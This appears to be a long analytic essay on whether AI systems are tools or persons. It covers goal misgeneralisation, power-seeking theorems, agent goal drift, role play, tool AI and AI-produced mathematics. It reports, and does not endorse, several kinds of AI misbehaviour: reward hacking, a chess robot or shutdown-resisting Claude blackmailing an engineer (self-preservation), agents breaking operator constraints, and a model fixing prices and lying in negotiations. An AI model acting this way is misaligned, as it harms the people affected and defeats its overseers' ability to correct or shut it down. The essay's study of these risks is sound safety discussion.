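A system can also go wrong when the criterion is right. Thorstad describes an agent that learned in training to open chests with keys. When researchers put it somewhere with plenty of keys, it collected the keys and ignored the chests. Collecting keys had always led to reward in training, and nothing there had separated it from opening chests. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation.

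The systems in these cases did not need to understand tomatoes, bricks or chests. It also makes little difference whether a finished system searches for plans while it runs. The tomato agent may have been following a simple learned habit, but training had already searched through many habits and strengthened the ones that scored well.

Thorstad doesn't find these cases alarming, because many involve very simple systems and none comes close to a failure that would endanger humanity. He says any language model can explain why it would be a mistake to collect keys and leave the chests shut. His point about the size of the harm so far is fair, but language models can also have the underlying fault. Jacob, one of the readers Deep Dish answers, lists reward hacking among their current problems. Another reader, Igor, is more hopeful, because reward hacking makes a product worse and so gives companies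 an early warning and a reason to fix it.

Igor's argument works best for faults that customers notice. Customers will stop buying an assistant that fails to do its job, but they may keep buying one that does the job by harming someone else. Anyone who watched the tomato agent could see its trick, but if the designers had looked only at its score, they would have thought it was doing very well.

If real tasks lack clear win conditions, as Deep Dish argues, training will often be less effective. That is only partly reassuring, because designers who train systems on such tasks anyway have to use some measurable substitute, such as how long people watch videos. The less closely the substitute matches what people want, the more ways a system has to score well without giving them what they want.

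Deutsch could classify all this as malfunction, which he accepts as one of the ordinary dangers of tools. The dichotomy would still hold, but premise 2 would be less reassuring, because this kind of malfunction gets more likely as the search gets more powerful. It can also be harder to notice than a fault in a drill, which the user can usually see, because a faulty optimiser may show its user only an excellent result.

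### Why would a chess robot resist the off switch?

The planner chose dumping because it happened to save money. Some means might help with almost any goal, and if these are dangerous, optimisers with very different goals could all end up using them. The claim that the same means are useful for many different final goals is called instrumental convergence.

Omohundro gave the argument its best-known early form in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007). He argues that without special precautions, even a chess-playing robot, if sufficiently advanced, will resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and take resources without regard for anyone's safety.

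He argues that a robot whose goal is to play chess will play none if somebody turns it off, so it will rank actions that prevent this above actions that allow it. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), he says that his nine-year-old nephew has no trouble explaining this to his friends. He makes a similar argument about resources. Space, time, energy and matter help with nearly every goal, and a goal that is only about chess gives no weight to the people who were using them. By "drives" he means tendencies that will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them, so he is not claiming that the robot has an instinct or fears death.

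AlphaZero is extremely good at chess, but it cannot resist being turned off, because it searches only positions on a board. Omohundro's argument applies only to a system that includes its off switch in its predictions and has some way of affecting the switch. Such a system would still not need explanatory knowledge in Deutsch's sense, because it could learn from records that games stop when the power goes off, without any explanation of why.

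The argument also assumes that the system consistently maximises something. Omohundro expects this because inconsistent preferences leave a system vulnerable. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles for ever, using up time and fuel, and other people could exploit them. According to a theorem in economics, an agent can avoid this vulnerability only if it behaves as though it maximises the expected value of some measure of its preferences. Omohundro expects a system that can rewrite itself to look for such weaknesses and remove them.

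Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, objects that a system can push towards a result without taking every opportunity to bring it about. She imagines a housekeeping machine made of a huge number of simple rules, such as "if body is in hallway, move North". It could tidy a house reliably, but it wouldn't discover strange new ways to do so, and nothing in it would push it to become more consistent. She also doubts that self-correction always helps. A system that prefers apples to bananas, values bananas and oranges equally, and prefers oranges to pears but pears to apples might try to remove the conflict by valuing oranges the same as pears, but its preferences would still be circular.

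She adds that the time scale of a goal matters. Someone who cares only about winning their current timed chess game has no reason to spend the afternoon raising money for better equipment. She also thinks companies may prefer systems that follow their roles predictably, much as employers often prefer staff who keep to the rules over those who pursue the company's success in unexpected ways.

Grace's objections weaken the case for expecting every advanced AI to grab resources, but they don't remove the problem with the planner. The planner isn't a maximiser in Omohundro's sense either, since it has no plans for its own future and doesn't protect itself. It compares 10,000 options once and stops, yet nine times out of ten it recommends dumping waste. The housekeeping machine might avoid this problem if people wrote its rules by hand, but if training chose the rules because they scored well,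 it could have the same fault as the tomato agent.

### What the power-seeking theorem proves

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) gives a mathematical version of part of Omohundro's argument. In its model, an agent moves between a finite number of states and receives a reward that depends on its current state. A policy is a rule for choosing what to do in each state, and an optimal policy is one that collects as much reward as possible.

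"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" defines power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. It measures the power of a state, roughly, by taking the best reward an agent could get by starting there and averaging it over many possible reward functions. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in a single state can expect an average of 1/2, while an agent that can choose the better of two states can expect 2/3, so having more options gives an agent more power.

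A simplified example shows why staying on is the best policy for most goals. Suppose a robot will end up permanently either off or in one of three rooms, which it can reach only by staying on. The rewards 1, 2, 5 and 9 can be assigned to these four outcomes in 24 ways. In six of them, "off" gets the highest reward. In the other 18, or three-quarters, the best policy is to avoid the off switch. Any four different numbers give the same result. With 99 rooms, the best policy would avoid the switch in 99% of cases.

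Turner and colleagues prove more generally that, in environments with suitable symmetries, for any reward function, at least half of the ways of shuffling its rewards among the states favour keeping options open. Many environments in which someone can shut the agent down have these symmetries. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) raises the figure from a half to three-quarters for one toy environment. It also suggests that in the video game Pac-Man perhaps only one reward function in a million would make it best to die immediately.

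The theorem doesn't show that any actual AI will seek power. It is about optimal policies, and a trained system may be far from optimal. "Most" means most of the shuffled reward functions, but engineers choose reward functions on purpose and could choose one that rewards the robot for switching itself off when asked. Turner and colleagues say they expect later work to extend the theory to learned policies. They make no claim about when AI might seek power on a large scale, and in their sense even a robot that stays on to choose between two rooms is seeking power.

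Thorstad focuses on the gap between this result and catastrophe. Power could help with many goals without many agents pursuing it, and many agents could pursue it without going so far that humanity permanently loses control. He says money would help with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. He thinks neither the informal arguments nor the theorems establish that AIs would go to such extremes.

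He is right that the theorems don't prove that much. But his bank example relies on values that a chess robot would have only if somebody gave them to it. To show that advanced AIs might have similar values, he asked the language model GPT-4o what it would do if its only aim were to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It listed sensible strategies. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, it refused and gave moral reasons.

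That may be encouraging evidence about language models, although a good answer to a question doesn't show which plan would rank first in a search through a million plans. It doesn't help Deutsch, because Thorstad expects advanced systems to behave better as a result of understanding what people mean and value, whereas premise 2 is supposed to reassure us about systems that understand nothing. A program that doesn't understand what a river is won't refuse to pollute it on moral grounds.

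### Knowledge that nobody thought of

In Deutsch's own theory, evolution is an optimiser that creates knowledge without being a person. Genes vary at random, and those that are copied more often become more common. Over many generations, this accumulates what Deutsch counts as knowledge, although no mind has explained anything. Yudkowsky calls natural selection our only competitor in general optimisation, because it produced beavers, bees and, indirectly, the spider's web.

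Natural selection also produces diseases, and it keeps making them resistant to our defences. If one bacterium in 100 million has a mutation that protects it from a drug, a patient carrying ten billion bacteria will have about 100 resistant ones before taking the first pill. As with the planner, selection then makes the rare exception common, because the drug kills the other bacteria and the survivors multiply until nearly all the bacteria are resistant.

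Bacteria evolve resistance to a drug without understanding it and without anyone setting them to do so. The same process works against synthetic drugs that never existed in nature. So a process can lack creativity in Deutsch's sense and still defeat a human invention that is new to it.

But the example also illustrates Deutsch's view of why people have the advantage. Once doctors understand resistance, they can give two drugs that bacteria need different mutations to survive. If the mutations are independent, only one bacterium in 10^16 will survive both drugs, so a patient with ten billion bacteria has about a one-in-a-million chance of carrying one. This is why doctors treat tuberculosis with several drugs at once. They can work out that a combination will help before trying it, while the bacteria can only keep mutating.

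### Will it stall in time?

The best defence of premise 2 is that such processes stall when they meet problems they can't foresee, while people can come up with a new idea. Deutsch's example is a dog that stays stuck in a bush because it can't make things briefly worse to get free. He told Patel that a dog could easily have a program for doing this if its ancestors had lived somewhere it was often useful. Evolution has a similar weakness, since it seldom reaches a better design if every path to it goes through worse ones.

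Chess programs don't share this weakness. An engine can sacrifice its queen to force checkmate, making its position look worse in order to win, without any concept of sacrifice. It only has to look far enough ahead. So we can learn little about the limits of a powerful search from the limits of the dog.

The defence is more convincing when people can change the game. AlphaZero could not stop an opponent from walking away from the board. An exchange can suspend trading, and an engineer can disconnect a server. If the optimiser has never encountered such a move and can't predict it, a person with a new idea can beat it even when it is far superior within its own domain. So far, this advantage has been enough against every game-playing program.

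The advantage is useful only if people notice the harm and respond in time. As with smallpox, the knowledge can come too late. The plague that reached Europe in 1347 killed at least a third of the population within a few years, and scientists didn't identify the bacterium until 1894.

Timing matters most when the harm multiplies. If something doubles every three days, one case becomes about 100,000 by day 50 and about a billion by day 90. An equally clever solution that arrives 40 days later faces roughly 10,000 times as much damage. This is true of an infection, and it would be true of a program that copies itself from one computer to another, as Omohundro's chess robot tries to do. We might also have less time to respond to a program than to evolving bacteria. Bacteria need at least several minutes for each generation, while AlphaZero played more than 1,300 games every second.

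Sometimes people never get a chance to use their advantage. The planner only has to recommend one plan that looks excellent, and the owners carry it out. If the plan hides the dumping well enough, they will start looking for a new idea only after the fish have died. The planner's inability to handle unforeseen problems would not help the owners, because it never had to face one.

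## Are language-model agents tools, persons or neither?

The planner that recommended dumping waste had no information about rivers, and it only made recommendations. A language-model agent can explain what the waste would do to the fish, and it carries out its own plans. It is therefore less like an ordinary tool, and many people find it natural to talk to one as if it were a person. Whether either "tool" or "person" fits depends on how engineers make these agents and on what the agents do when nobody is choosing their steps.

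### How engineers make an agent

Engineers first pre-train a neural network by running an enormous amount of text through it and adjusting its weights so that it gives a higher probability to the token that came next. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, write the result as P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ), the probability of each possible next token given all the tokens so far. To produce text, an ordinary program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the network again.

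To predict text well, a language model must do more than count words. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah 2026), a post for the AI company Anthropic, gives the example of a worked solution to 347 × 28, which a model can continue correctly only if it has learned some way of multiplying. A model must also track what characters in a story want. In one story, Linda asks David to recommend her for a job he also wants, and the model had him write a lukewarm reference.

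In post-training, the next stage, engineers present the text as a dialogue between a user and an assistant, and adjust the weights to make helpful answers more likely and harmful ones less likely. They also reward the model for solving problems whose answers a program can check, mostly in mathematics and code. The model can then learn methods that no human text contains.

Finally, engineers put the model in a loop. For example, a user might ask an agent to find out why a payroll program pays some staff twice. The model writes a plan and a command to list the program's files. Another program runs the command and adds the list to the model's input. The model opens a file, changes a line that looks wrong and runs a test. If the test fails, the error message goes into the input too, and the model tries something else. It may keep notes in a file so that it can continue after its input grows too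 long.

Nobody wrote out the agent's steps, as a programmer did for the payroll program. People chose the text for pre-training and which answers and results to reward in post-training, and the user then described the result they wanted. Human instructions can forbid some steps or require approval for them, but they don't fix each step once the loop starts. If the agent had ten commands to choose from at each of 20 steps, there would be 10^20 possible sequences, far too many for anyone to check in advance.

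### A checklist for both sides

The dichotomy requires certain things of a tool and others of a person. Current agents don't fully meet either set.

| | Requirement | Do current agents meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| **Tool** | Its makers set its behaviour | Partly |
| **Tool** | It doesn't choose subgoals | No |
| **Tool** | It does nothing beyond the task | Not reliably |
| **Person** | It has lasting aims of its own | Weak and mixed evidence |
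| **Person** | Argument can change its aims | Yes, but often only for a while, and bad arguments may work too |
| **Person** | It creates new explanations | Disputed |

Developers influence a model's behaviour without knowing everything they are teaching it. Marks and colleagues describe an experiment in which training a model to use archaic names for birds led it to state that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the nineteenth century. In another, researchers trained a model to write insecure code in reply to simple requests, and it also expressed a wish to harm people. When the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code, the model learned to write it without becoming hostile. So developers can often correct such effects, but they may have to discover them first.

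Agents are designed to choose their own subgoals so that users don't have to specify each one. In a simulation, researchers asked Claude Opus 4.6 to run a business for maximum profit. The model chose to fix prices with other sellers to reach that goal, and it also lied in negotiations.

Whether an agent stays within its task depends partly on the task. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) gave coding agents tasks with constraints set by the operator. They broke some constraints much more readily than others, depending on the values involved, the pressure on the agents and how much text had accumulated. Even rare lapses add up in a long task. An agent with an independent 0.1% chance of overstepping at each step has about a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 1,000 steps.

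### Does an agent have aims that last?

The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) treats a model's reports of what it wants as weak evidence. Many researchers instead have models choose between pairs of options thousands of times and look for a pattern in the choices. Mazeika and colleagues did this with 23 models and argued that coherent values emerge as models get larger. The pattern held after translation into seven languages and changes of wording.

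A model's preferences hold up less well when the task changes. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026, *LLMs Contain Multitudes*) collected more than 1.2 million choices from five models, sometimes asking the question directly and sometimes embedding it in the task of writing a news article, a school essay, a Reddit post or a video script. The models' broad priorities hardly changed, but the rates at which they traded one outcome for another shifted by a median factor of 2.47. A model that treated one outcome as worth ten of another might, in a different context, treat it as worth about four, or about 25. Choices about harm and self-preservation were among the less stable. In a related test on countries, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to context and the smallest model was the least sensitive.

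Some preferences are steadier. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026) had eight models choose between films. At the setting that removes most randomness, they gave the same answer at least 95.9% of the time on average. In the four larger models, rankings from similarly worded questions had correlations of 0.84 to 0.88. The correlation with the other rankings fell to about 0.3 when the question was which film to recommend to a general audience. That fall may be sensible, because many people wouldn't recommend their favourite film to everyone.

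*Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) gave 82 models the same voting problem in two wordings. The models chose one of the options in 4.3% of trials with the first wording and 68.8% with the second, even though the two were logically equivalent. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) found that some models' preferences between short-term and long-term rewards moved by more than 20 percentage points across eight scenarios, while others barely moved.

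People also change their minds when somebody rewords a question, so this doesn't prove that models have no aims. But it is hard to say which aims belong to the model if they depend on whether it is writing an essay or a video script.

An agent also needs to keep an aim while it works. The *Technical Report* (2025) on goal drift gave agents a goal and then exposed them to pressure towards a competing one, in runs of more than 100,000 tokens. All of them tended to drift in long, demanding runs, partly because they increasingly copied patterns in the accumulated text. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) found that more recent agents kept to the goal of maximising a fictional hedge fund's profits. But when their input included the record of a weaker agent that had drifted, they often continued the drift.

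Agents that resisted goal drift better would be more reliable, but they could also be more dangerous. *Inherited Goal Drift* points out that agents' difficulty sticking to a goal currently limits the risk that they will deceive people over long periods. An agent that followed a harmful goal without drifting would be closer to the fixated optimisers that Bostrom and Omohundro worry about.

### Can argument change what an agent does?

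According to premise 3, people can reason with an artificial person about its aims. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested how much conversation changes a model's stated beliefs. They asked each model about moral dilemmas and about requests that some models refuse for safety reasons, had another model argue with it, and then asked the same questions again. After ten rounds of debate, 54.7% of GPT-5's stated beliefs had shifted, compared with 24.9% of Claude Sonnet 4's.

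They also tested the models' actions by asking a model what action it would take or giving it imitation tools to choose from. Another model then judged which position the action supported. The table shows the percentage of cases that shifted after different kinds of one-sided persuasion. "Elite cues" are appeals to the views of prominent people.

| Kind of persuasion | GPT-5, beliefs | GPT-5, actions | Claude Sonnet 4, beliefs | Claude Sonnet 4, actions |
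|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | 72.7 | 43.3 | 27.2 | 37.8 |
| Values | 60.8 | 40.0 | 22.8 | 40.6 |
| Norms | 62.9 | 43.9 | 22.4 | 38.9 |
| Empathy | 65.7 | 41.7 | 29.3 | 36.7 |
| Elite cues | 64.4 | 41.1 | 15.1 | 43.9 |

Arguments can clearly change what these models do. But openness to persuasion is reassuring only if good reasons work better than bad ones, and in Geng and colleagues' study the kind of persuasion made little difference to the models' actions. Elite cues changed Claude's stated beliefs least and its actions most. The study didn't grade the arguments by quality, so it doesn't directly test whether the models respond to reasons. Still, a system that anyone can persuade, including a criminal, is not the person Deutsch hopes to reason with.

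Models can also change their answers when nobody is trying to persuade them. Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its answers on political questions after reading texts from the opposing side. These changes come from the model's input and leave its weights unchanged. If a user persuades an agent that its aim is wrong and then starts a new session without saved notes, the agent will start with the old aim, whereas a person who has changed her mind usually still holds the new view the next day.

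The last item on the checklist, new explanations, depends on whether models have produced new knowledge, which Deutsch and many AI researchers dispute.

### Does anything have to be at stake?

Some critics think it is a mistake even to call these systems agents. In *AI is not an agent*, an essay for the Oxford Internet Institute, Margaryan (2025) responds to the historian Yuval Harari's claim that AI is an agent and not a tool. Margaryan defines an agent as something that acts with forethought, intentionality, self-reactiveness and self-reflexivity, and says that machines currently can't do this.

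She gives no tests for the four features. An agent that plans a repair and changes the plan when a test fails has forethought in a practical sense. If she means conscious intention, the agent may well have none, but it can still delete the payroll records. Her essay is also partly a recommendation, since she writes that AI "should remain firmly under human control". That aim is reasonable, but it implies that AI might not stay under control by itself.

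Deep Dish gives a more detailed argument that a language model wants nothing. It starts from the theory that every living thing acts to keep itself from falling apart. A body, for example, predicts that its blood pressure will be within a certain range, and relaxes its blood vessels to make the prediction come true. An amoeba does something similar by simpler means. A language model has no such variables to keep within range, and its mistakes have no consequences for it once training is over. It can imitate someone who wants things, but "there's nothing at stake" for the model.

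An interest in their own survival may explain why animals have desires, but it is less convincing as a condition for pursuing a goal. A heat-seeking missile has no such interest, and it destroys itself when it succeeds, yet it corrects its course every time the target turns. Its designers had something at stake, but a pilot trying to escape still has to treat the missile itself as pursuing the plane.

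In a reply to readers, Deep Dish gives a more useful list of what an agent needs: a standing reward signal, a persistent state and a way of acting on the world. A model in a loop with tools can act, and its notes give it a kind of persistent state. It usually gets no reward signal while it works, because its weights are frozen, but it keeps the habits that reward produced in training. The author admits that his theory of agency is "more like a strong hunch than anything else".

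He also discusses the test in which Claude blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. He writes that Claude "happily dies billions of times a day" and that researchers had prompted it to play a part. He thinks this shows that Claude had no real desire behind the blackmail. His argument leaves open what would happen if somebody gave the same part to an agent with a real email account.

### Role play

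In 2023, Shanahan and colleagues developed the idea that a language model plays a part. They illustrate it with a game of twenty questions, in which a player tries to guess the object a model is supposedly thinking of. When the player gives up, the model names an object that fits all its answers. If the player regenerates that last answer, the model may name a different object that fits equally well, because it never settled on one at the start.

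"Role play with large language models" argues that a model never settles on a single character. The model can continue a conversation as many different characters would, and each new sentence rules some of them out. Bing's chatbot told a user that it would probably choose its own survival over his. The paper attributes this answer to the many characters in the chatbot's training text who fear death, calls it "role-play all the way down", and denies that anyone in the machine was afraid.

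Shanahan and colleagues note that an agent playing twenty questions could commit to an object by recording it in hidden notes. Today's agents keep notes, so they can commit to a plan in a way that a bare model can't. The account is also mainly about models before post-training, and Shanahan and colleagues say it is unclear whether it still holds afterwards.

Marks and colleagues extend this idea to finished assistants. They think that pre-training teaches a model to simulate many characters and that post-training selects and refines one, the Assistant. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a line about hiding its secret goal, the model wrote that the goal was making paperclips. Its training is unlikely to have rewarded an interest in paperclips, so the answer probably came from the many stories about AI that mention making them.

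They are less sure whether the Assistant is the only source of goals. At one extreme, the model resembles an operating system that runs the character and has no aims of its own. At the other, it resembles an alien creature that plays the Assistant for its own reasons. They call this creature a shoggoth, after a monster in horror fiction. Between these extremes, the model might have learned a simple rule for switching characters. For instance, if its makers rewarded it for keeping users engaged, it might switch to whichever character kept each user talking, though none of the characters had that aim.

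The difference matters for premise 3. If all the goals belong to the Assistant, talking to it might change them. But if a switching rule decides which character appears, the user could win every argument with the character without affecting the rule.

Marks and colleagues also describe a risk close to Deutsch's slave revolt, but without assuming that the AIs are persons. A model that has learned from human writing might predict that a mistreated Assistant would resent its makers, and so have it sabotage their work. They therefore recommend treating the Assistant as if it had moral status, whether or not it does.

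*Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) defends "realism about characters", the view that a simulated character with a mind can emerge as the user and the model predict each other's behaviour. It takes no position on whether such a character is conscious. Even if realism is right, the character wouldn't be a person in Deutsch's sense unless it could also create explanations.

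The danger an AI poses may not depend on which of these accounts is true. Ali Afroz told Deep Dish that what worries people is an AI that acts like a superintelligent agent, whether or not it has goals of its own. The author answered that this is possible only in the sense that a smashed cup might reassemble itself. That answer is about likelihood and gives no reason to think that imitation would be harmless. Shanahan and colleagues agree with Afroz on the main point. They write that if an agent with access to bank accounts cheats someone out of real money, the victim will get little comfort from learning that it was only playing a role.

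### Is an imitator safe?

There is still a case that role play can't lead to the worst outcomes. Cohen and Hutter argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that a system trained only to imitate humans would very probably not cause human extinction by taking control of the world. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept extinction if they had it. A system that did both would be an extremely poor imitation of a human, and an advanced imitator should imitate humans well.

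Cohen and Hutter also answer six arguments to the contrary. The essayist Gwern Branwen, for example, imagined a model that starts to treat its own output as the story of an AI taking over the world, and so continues it. They reply that a human author doesn't know how to take over the world, so a good imitation of one would describe a takeover without including a plan that worked. This is a strong answer about takeover, but many human authors know how to steal a password, so an imitator playing a villain might too.

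Their argument leaves out disasters that don't require total control, such as a disease that someone makes with an imitator's help. It also stops applying once a model is trained on reward instead of imitation. Suppose 1% of programmers would cheat to pass a test, so a good imitator cheats 1% of the time. If cheating earns more reward and each round of training doubles the odds of it, the odds will rise from 1:99 to about 10:1 after ten rounds. The model will then cheat about 91% of the time and no longer imitate programmers well.

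Cohen and Hutter themselves exclude reinforcement-learning agents and similar long-term planners from their safety argument, because engineers train these to be as competent as possible. They think governments will have to restrict such systems. Today's agents combine pre-training with reinforcement learning, so the safety argument is strongest for the pre-trained model and weakens the more a company rewards the agent for results.

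### Keeping AI a tool

If agents don't reliably behave like tools, people could try to build AI that does. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed this in 2012 under the name "tool AI". His example was Google Maps, which works out and displays a route but lets the driver decide whether to take it. This would prevent a system from acting on its own, but it wouldn't have helped the factory owners in the earlier example, whose planner also only displayed its best plan.

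Branwen argued in 2016 that such tools tend to become agents. A system that can act is more useful than one that waits for a person to approve each step. It can also learn faster, because it can choose which information to gather and see the results of what it tries. Companies therefore have two reasons to remove the person. Since then, companies have turned chatbots into agents by giving them tools and putting them in loops, as one would expect from Branwen's argument.

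In 2019 the engineer Eric Drexler described an alternative to a single superintelligent agent, in which many specialised AI services, each with a limited task, together do whatever such an agent could do. They could also automate the research that produces better services. Pinker also prefers specialised tools. In the conversation Walker hosted, he asked why anyone would want one machine that could both fly us across the Atlantic and do brain surgery, since specialisation is so much more efficient. Deutsch replied that a universal machine can be cheaper, as it was for washing machines. So far language models fit Deutsch's reply better, since the same model can write code, translate and plan a holiday. Drexler's services could still be safer, but only if people keep the tasks limited even when broader ones would be cheaper.

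The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who founded the organisation LawZero, described a different way to train AI in an April 2026 interview with the podcaster Robert Wiblin. He thinks that imitating people gives models human drives such as self-preservation, and that rewarding them for pleasing people adds hidden goals. His project, Scientist AI, would instead train a model to estimate the probability that a statement is true.

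The training text would be much the same as now, but with labels that separate established facts from things somebody said. If many people write that the Earth is flat, the model should conclude that they hold a false belief, because that best explains why they write it. Like a weather model, the resulting predictor would have no preferences about the state of the world. Companies could first use it as a guardrail that estimates how likely an agent's next action is to cause harm and blocks the action if the risk is too high.

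Bengio also plans an agent version, because that is what companies want. It would choose actions using the predictor's estimates of how likely each one is to achieve the user's goal safely. Since the same model would be both agent and guardrail, he thinks neither would try to outwit the other. But a search can find a guardrail's mistakes without trying to outwit it. The factory planner could do so when it compared enough plans to include some that the filter had missed. Bengio wants the predictor to report its uncertainty about each estimate, which would help if that uncertainty were highest for the plans it had misjudged.

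Bengio says he has mathematical guarantees that the system would be very unlikely to do harm of its own accord, though he had not published the proofs when he spoke to Wiblin. Critics doubt that the method would be so sound in practice, and think it may arrive too late to matter. Wiblin asked why the leading companies weren't investing in it if it could be as capable as Bengio hopes. Bengio answered that they don't really understand it yet, and that competition keeps them focused on small improvements to what they already have.

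By then, LawZero had raised about $35 million, but a model as large as the leading ones would cost billions. Its researchers planned to train small models from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size. They also planned to adapt existing models. This approach is cheaper and could soon show whether honesty improves, but it loses the mathematical guarantees.

Even a complete success would leave the dangers of an ordinary tool, because the guarantees don't cover people who use the system to do harm or who remove its guardrail. Bengio told Wiblin that a small group using AI to build a worldwide dictatorship is now probably a more likely catastrophe than AI escaping human control.

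## Have AI systems produced new knowledge?

If today's AI systems are all tools, as Deutsch believes, none of them has ever created an explanation. The idea that machines can't do this is older than electronic computers. In 1843 Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed. She saw that it might compose music as well as do sums, but wrote that it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do.

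In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing answered the objection that a machine can never surprise us. He wrote that machines often surprised him, largely because he had been careless in working out what they would do. He expected critics to credit the surprise to a creative act in his own mind rather than to the machine, and replied that being surprised by a person or a book takes the same creative act. He also thought the objection relied on the false assumption that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it. Euclid's axioms imply his theorems, but somebody still had to find the proofs. So a machine that only draws conclusions from what people gave it may still arrive at something nobody knew.

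Deutsch can't accept Lovelace's remark as a claim about every computer, because he thinks a computer could run an artificial person. But he accepts something like it about the programs people know how to write. To prove him wrong, one of these programs would have to reach a new explanation of how or why something is so through its own guesses and criticism. The explanation would only have to be new to the program, just as a child is being creative when she works out why her father is gathering sticks, even though he already knows the reason.

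### Sixty-eight open problems

The clearest evidence comes from mathematics, though it began with a mistaken claim. In October 2025, Kevin Weil of OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that Thomas Bloom, who runs a website listing Erdős's problems, corrected the claim. "Open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found published solutions he had missed, which was useful but produced no new knowledge.

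OpenAI (2026) made a much stronger claim in May 2026, when it announced that one of its models had disproved a conjecture about a question Erdős posed in 1946. Erdős asked how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart when a given number of points are placed on a flat surface. Four points at the corners of a unit square give four such pairs, but four points at the corners of two unit equilateral triangles that share a side give five. Mathematicians had tried for nearly 80 years to find out how the maximum number of pairs grows as points are added.

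Companies choose which of their successes to announce, so a test with a fixed set of problems is more informative. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes such a test. Bloom chose 68 of the 652 problems still open on his site, looking for the most difficult and significant. Five models each got one attempt at each problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. They had to write their answers in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The models had no access to the internet or to papers dated after 2022, and nobody knew a solution to any of the problems in August 2026, so they couldn't look one up as GPT-5 had.

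GPT-6 Astra, from OpenAI, solved two of the 68 problems, and the other four models solved none. Epoch then gave Astra more attempts, often with a larger budget, and it solved three more.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproof | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproof | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proof | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $363 |
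| 571 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The attempts cost over $220,000 in total, or about $44,000 per problem solved, and 172 attempts at other problems failed. Epoch concluded that such breakthroughs are real but still fairly uncommon. They quickly became more common. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October, counting solutions by anybody, with or without AI. Many of those solutions came from the several hundred papers OpenAI released that month.

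In Epoch's test, a mathematician chose the problems and a program checked the answers. Each attempt continued until the model succeeded or ran out of time or money, so the model could not drop a problem for a more interesting one. The test therefore shows what a model can do with a problem it is given, but almost nothing about which problems it would choose.

### Does a proof explain anything?

Some proofs explain why a theorem is true much better than others. For example, if you add up the odd numbers in order from 1, the total is always a square number, as in 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 = 16 = 4². You can see why if you start with one tile and add L-shaped layers of 3, 5 and 7 tiles around two sides, because each layer makes a larger square. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map, partly by having a computer check nearly 2,000 cases. Their proof convinced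 many mathematicians that the theorem was true, but didn't make them feel they knew why.

Lean would accept a valid proof whether it was illuminating or tedious, and somebody still has to decide whether a result matters. As SiliconANGLE (2026) points out, a mathematician must also confirm that the statement in Lean matches the original problem. Epoch expects the nature of Astra's solutions to be informative but says mathematicians will need time to digest them.

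The models seem to work rather like Popper's account of how knowledge grows. A model proposes an argument, finds a fault in it and tries another. Lean can reject a bad step, but it doesn't supply the next idea to try. Deutsch could answer that Lean gives the model a perfect test of success, as the rules of chess did for AlphaZero. He thinks nobody could write such a test for explanations in general, so a model that can find a proof might still be unable to explain dark matter.

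That is a good reason not to infer too much from mathematics, but it is a narrower claim than Lovelace's. Nobody knew how to order a computer to disprove Erdős's conjecture, only how to train a program that might do it and how to check whether it had succeeded.

### 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts produced with an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The company had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant enough, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The average result used as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. An independent advisory group of mathematicians said the batch includes solutions to hundreds of open questions but didn't endorse the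 findings.

About 42% of the main results have proofs in Lean, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a mistaken plus or minus sign had invalidated the argument in one and a construction used in the other two. It also revised 14 others. The three withdrawals, out of 722 manuscripts, reflect only serious errors found within a day. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable and some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

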